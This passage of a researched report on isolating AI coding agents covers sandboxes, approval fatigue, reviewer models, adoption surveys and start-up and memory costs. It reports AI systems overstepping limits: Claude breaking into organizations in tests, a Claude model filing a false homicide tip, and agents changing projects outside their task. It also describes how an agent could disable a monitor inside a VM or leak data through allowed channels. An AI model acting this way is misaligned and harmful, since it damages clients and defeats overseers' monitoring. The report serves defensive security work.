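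Trail of Bits also recommends installing security fixes quickly, because some stable Linux releases receive them late. The delay matters more when an agent can turn a published flaw into a working attack before the update arrives. Fast updates can't remove flaws that nobody has reported, so the company also advises giving agents fewer privileges, monitoring them, limiting how long they run and starting each job in a clean environment.

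The services that a sandbox can contact need similar care. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist can reach everything that service can reach. A service that client A's sandbox uses to download packages should therefore not have open access to the internet or to client B's systems. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent a single compromised workload or service from opening access to the internet or other internal networks. The developer could put the most sensitive client on a separate computer, so that an agent that escapes from client A's virtual machine doesn't find client B's files on the host.

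An imperfect boundary can still be worth having. In the earlier calculation with 20 projects and a 1% chance of compromise for each, every project in a shared process had an exposure of 18.2%. Suppose half of all compromises also break through the boundary to every other project, which is a very pessimistic assumption for most agents. Exposure is then

$$1-(1-0.01)(1-0.01\times 0.5)^{19} \approx 10.0\%$$

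This is ten times the figure for a perfect boundary, but only slightly more than half the figure for no boundary. It also assumes that an escaped agent can use everything it finds.

### Failures that nobody reports

The number of reports about broken boundaries and permitted channels can't show which failure is more common. A failure rate requires a count of how often agents tried to cross a boundary, and case reports almost never include one. In Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006, the larger number counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it tried. The resulting fraction, about 1 in 23,500, therefore doesn't measure the strength of a boundary or the model's tendency to test it.

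Published cases overrepresent failures because successful defenses mostly go unrecorded. If client A's agent tries to upload a file and an egress rule blocks the connection, there is at most a line in a log, and the developer may not learn that there was an attack.

Many failures also go unnoticed. Two of the three organizations that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests had not detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a later disclosure that a Claude model had submitted a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026. Anthropic discovered this on September 28. At OpenAI, an internal team saw some of the unusual activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident in early July didn't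 know the significance of that activity.

Leaks through permitted channels are especially hard to find afterward. Anthropic notes that the log of such a leak contains only a successful, authorized request. Isolation can make detection harder, because companies' security software on employees' computers can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs from Cowork, but only after the fact.

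Which cases get published also depends on who looks for flaws and who is willing to disclose them. Anthropic's products appear often here partly because the company describes its own failures and invites outsiders to report flaws, so a simple count would make it look worse than a more secretive competitor. Invariant Labs, PromptArmor and Noma Labs all sell security products or services for AI, which gives them a reason to look for such problems and emphasize them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, nine days apart in July, don't establish a pattern across the industry.

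Both demonstrations of private code leaking into a public repository used repositories that the researchers controlled. They show that the attack works, but nobody knows how many real clients have had code leaked this way.

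## What isolation costs and how many people use it

In everyday use, the main alternative to isolation is the approval prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring an approval or a warning before risky actions, while 53% restricted what the agent could access. Prompts take almost no setup, but they protect a project only if the developer reads them.

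### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, but people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up (approval fatigue).

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the result to support its move to "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions in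 place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Independent surveys have found similar results. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, and 21% did so when the agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly better at reviewing its actions. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for experience with agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 33.6% of 107 practitioners had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. People may not notice or admit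 such habits, so the true shares could be higher.

Many users also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

### What a fall in prompts measures

When Anthropic added the command sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the harness no longer had to request approval for commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits. This is more convenient, but the drop doesn't measure security, since skipping every prompt would reduce the number by 100% without protecting anything. Commands in the default sandbox can still read client B's folder without causing a prompt.

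A user may see few prompts even when commands run outside the sandbox. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code can retry a command without the sandbox, and that it doesn't ask first if one of the user's standing rules allows the command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost any program. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but the other modes apply them.

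Fewer prompts could improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully. An 84% reduction would cut a session's prompts from 100 to 16, keeping the developer in the range where testers did best. Even in that range, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

A sandbox can also make people less careful. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of the practitioners they surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This is reasonable if the environment contains only client A's files and credentials, but not if the developer has mounted all three projects there.

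### How many developers use a sandbox

Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people before building *SideKernel*, a microVM sandbox for Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were running them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried.

Prasakis used a convenience sample, recruiting people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online channels. A third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects real adoption to be significantly lower. Even if the 68 people had been chosen at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 27% to 50%.

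The share also depends on what counts as a sandbox. Seven of the people who had "never" used one said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, and counting them as users would raise the share to 49%. But a single virtual machine that holds every client's files also counts as a sandbox in this survey, so the share of people who separate their projects is probably smaller than either figure.

The 33 current and former users reported these difficulties most often:

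| Difficulty | People |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting network connections to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |

Nine of the 26 current sandbox users had no significant difficulties, but six of the seven who had stopped using one said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, which was the most common reason, and 11 didn't know of a good option. Easier products would help, but many developers would first have to learn that they exist.

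Larger surveys don't show how common sandboxes are. The 53% who restricted access in the survey by Wu and colleagues may have used a virtual machine or only a permission rule. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that agent use rose from 31% to 59% in about a year, and that 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The 63% figure describes how people supervise agents, not what the agents can access. Anthropic's figure for sessions without permission prompts is also hard to interpret, because some of those sessions may run inside containers, where skipping prompts is much safer.

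### Start-up time, speed and memory

Wang and Zheng compared their command sandbox, Sandlock, with other mechanisms on Linux:

| Mechanism | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail (a similar tool) | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

The benchmarks cover only Sandlock and standard Docker, which runs with administrator rights. Docker took roughly 260 milliseconds to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The other figures are useful as orders of magnitude, but they don't prove that a microVM always starts faster than a container. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites earlier work in which kernel isolation added very little delay, so much of a container's start-up time probably comes from other preparation.

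Ghosh cites boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, but a first run can take much longer. A full test of the system built on it took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image, booting and running the checks.

Once a sandbox is running, the slowdown depends on the work. When Wang and Zheng tested the database program Redis, Sandlock made no measurable difference to the number of requests it handled per second, while Docker cut it to about 76% of the normal rate. Sandlock's supervisor adds about 35 microseconds to a small network exchange when it has to check the destination. For gVisor, *Caging the Agents* reports 2 to 5 milliseconds more for each new connection and 20% to 40% more overhead for reading files in sequence. Model responses in the same system took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would barely notice the network delay. A large software build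 that reads thousands of files might slow down more.

Virtual machines also use more memory. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that each one has to hold its own kernel and background services. How much more depends on the guest system and on whether the host can reclaim memory the guest isn't using.

### Ten projects at once

Suppose a developer has ten agents working on ten projects, and each agent runs 30 commands a minute. That rate is high but plausible, since Wang and Zheng write that one task may start commands dozens of times a minute. The table uses the start-up times they measured, 6 milliseconds for Sandlock and about 264 milliseconds for Docker.

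| Arrangement | Sandboxes started in an hour | Total start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock around each command | 18,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| A new Docker container for each command | 18,000 | 79 minutes |
| One Docker container for each project, kept running | 10 | 2.6 seconds |

The 79 minutes are spread over ten agents, so each loses about 8 minutes of its hour. The calculation assumes that starting many sandboxes at once doesn't slow any of them down, which is optimistic for a laptop.

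A container that starts once per project adds almost no start-up time, and it can enclose the whole agent. The developer could also run Sandlock inside it to limit individual commands, if the container's restrictions allow it.

With ten microVMs, the developer would probably run out of memory before start-up time became a problem. With a limit of 2 GB each, the microVMs could need up to 20 GB in total, and Wang and Zheng's test machine had 8 GB. Ten agents in containers also need memory for their programs, but not for ten extra kernels.

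### Costs that benchmarks miss

Most of the difficulties in Prasakis's survey take up a person's time, which speed tests don't measure. Each new environment needs the right tools, settings and logins, and a developer with ten clients may have to set these up ten times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

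An organization can do some of the work of isolating projects once for everybody. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) describes a harness Gore built that installs with one command and includes an operating-system sandbox. The sandbox worked as well in this harness as it did when Gore added it to commercial agents, although the tests checked only basic functions. Someone still has to choose which files each project needs.

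Separate environments can also hold copies of the same libraries, which take up disk space and need separate updates. Sharing a read-only base avoids much of this. Ghosh's system builds a disk image once, keeps it for later jobs and stores each job's changes elsewhere.

Sharing a writable base is riskier because it can reconnect isolated projects. SideKernel has a `save` command that keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, which spares the developer from repeating the setup. The command runs inside the sandbox, so if a hijacked agent working for client A can use it, the agent could plant a program that later runs beside client B's files. Prasakis openly favors convenience over strict defaults in several places, including this one.

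Some jobs legitimately involve several projects. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions that work across code repositories at the software company Gusto used to stall over folder access. For such jobs, a temporary environment that contains only the necessary folders is safer than mounting the parent folder. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent a whole workspace for a change to one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

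We don't know how often people widen mounts to get work done. Permission rules give some idea of how tempting it is, since the share of Claude Code users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Companies' security software also can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic says corporate security teams raised this problem when they evaluated Cowork. A company could put a monitor inside the virtual machine, but an agent with administrator rights there might disable it. A monitor outside can record only what crosses the boundary. Ghosh's system, for example, keeps signed records of outgoing connections and of commands the host starts, but not of each command the agent runs inside. A malicious package could search client A's files for passwords without leaving a record until it tried to send them somewhere.

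Many individual developers would lose little, because only 20% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. But a company that has to monitor every computer might reject the sandbox because of this loss.

### What logical controls cost

Logical controls avoid much of this setup and can take an action's purpose into account, but they need attention or computation for as long as the agent works. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding, even though most said agents reduced their workload.

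Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily relieve people of these decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which 113 people supervised the same simulated day of agent actions in one of three ways: reviewing every action, letting a model handle some of them, or writing four standing rules. Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked the least overreach. People set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when prompted, and they then approved most of the harmful actions.

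A model can do the reviewing instead, as in auto mode. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the repository's history.

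Gore tried another automatic check, filtering text for malicious instructions before it reached the agent, but dropped the filters from the harness because they added too much overhead.

A developer who reads prompts carefully can save time by setting up a boundary. Suppose the setup takes 30 minutes, and the developer gets 50 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds reading each one. If the boundary removes 84% of the prompts, it saves 7 minutes a day, which makes up for the setup time within a week. A developer who approves everything without reading saves almost no time and may decide the boundary isn't worth the effort.
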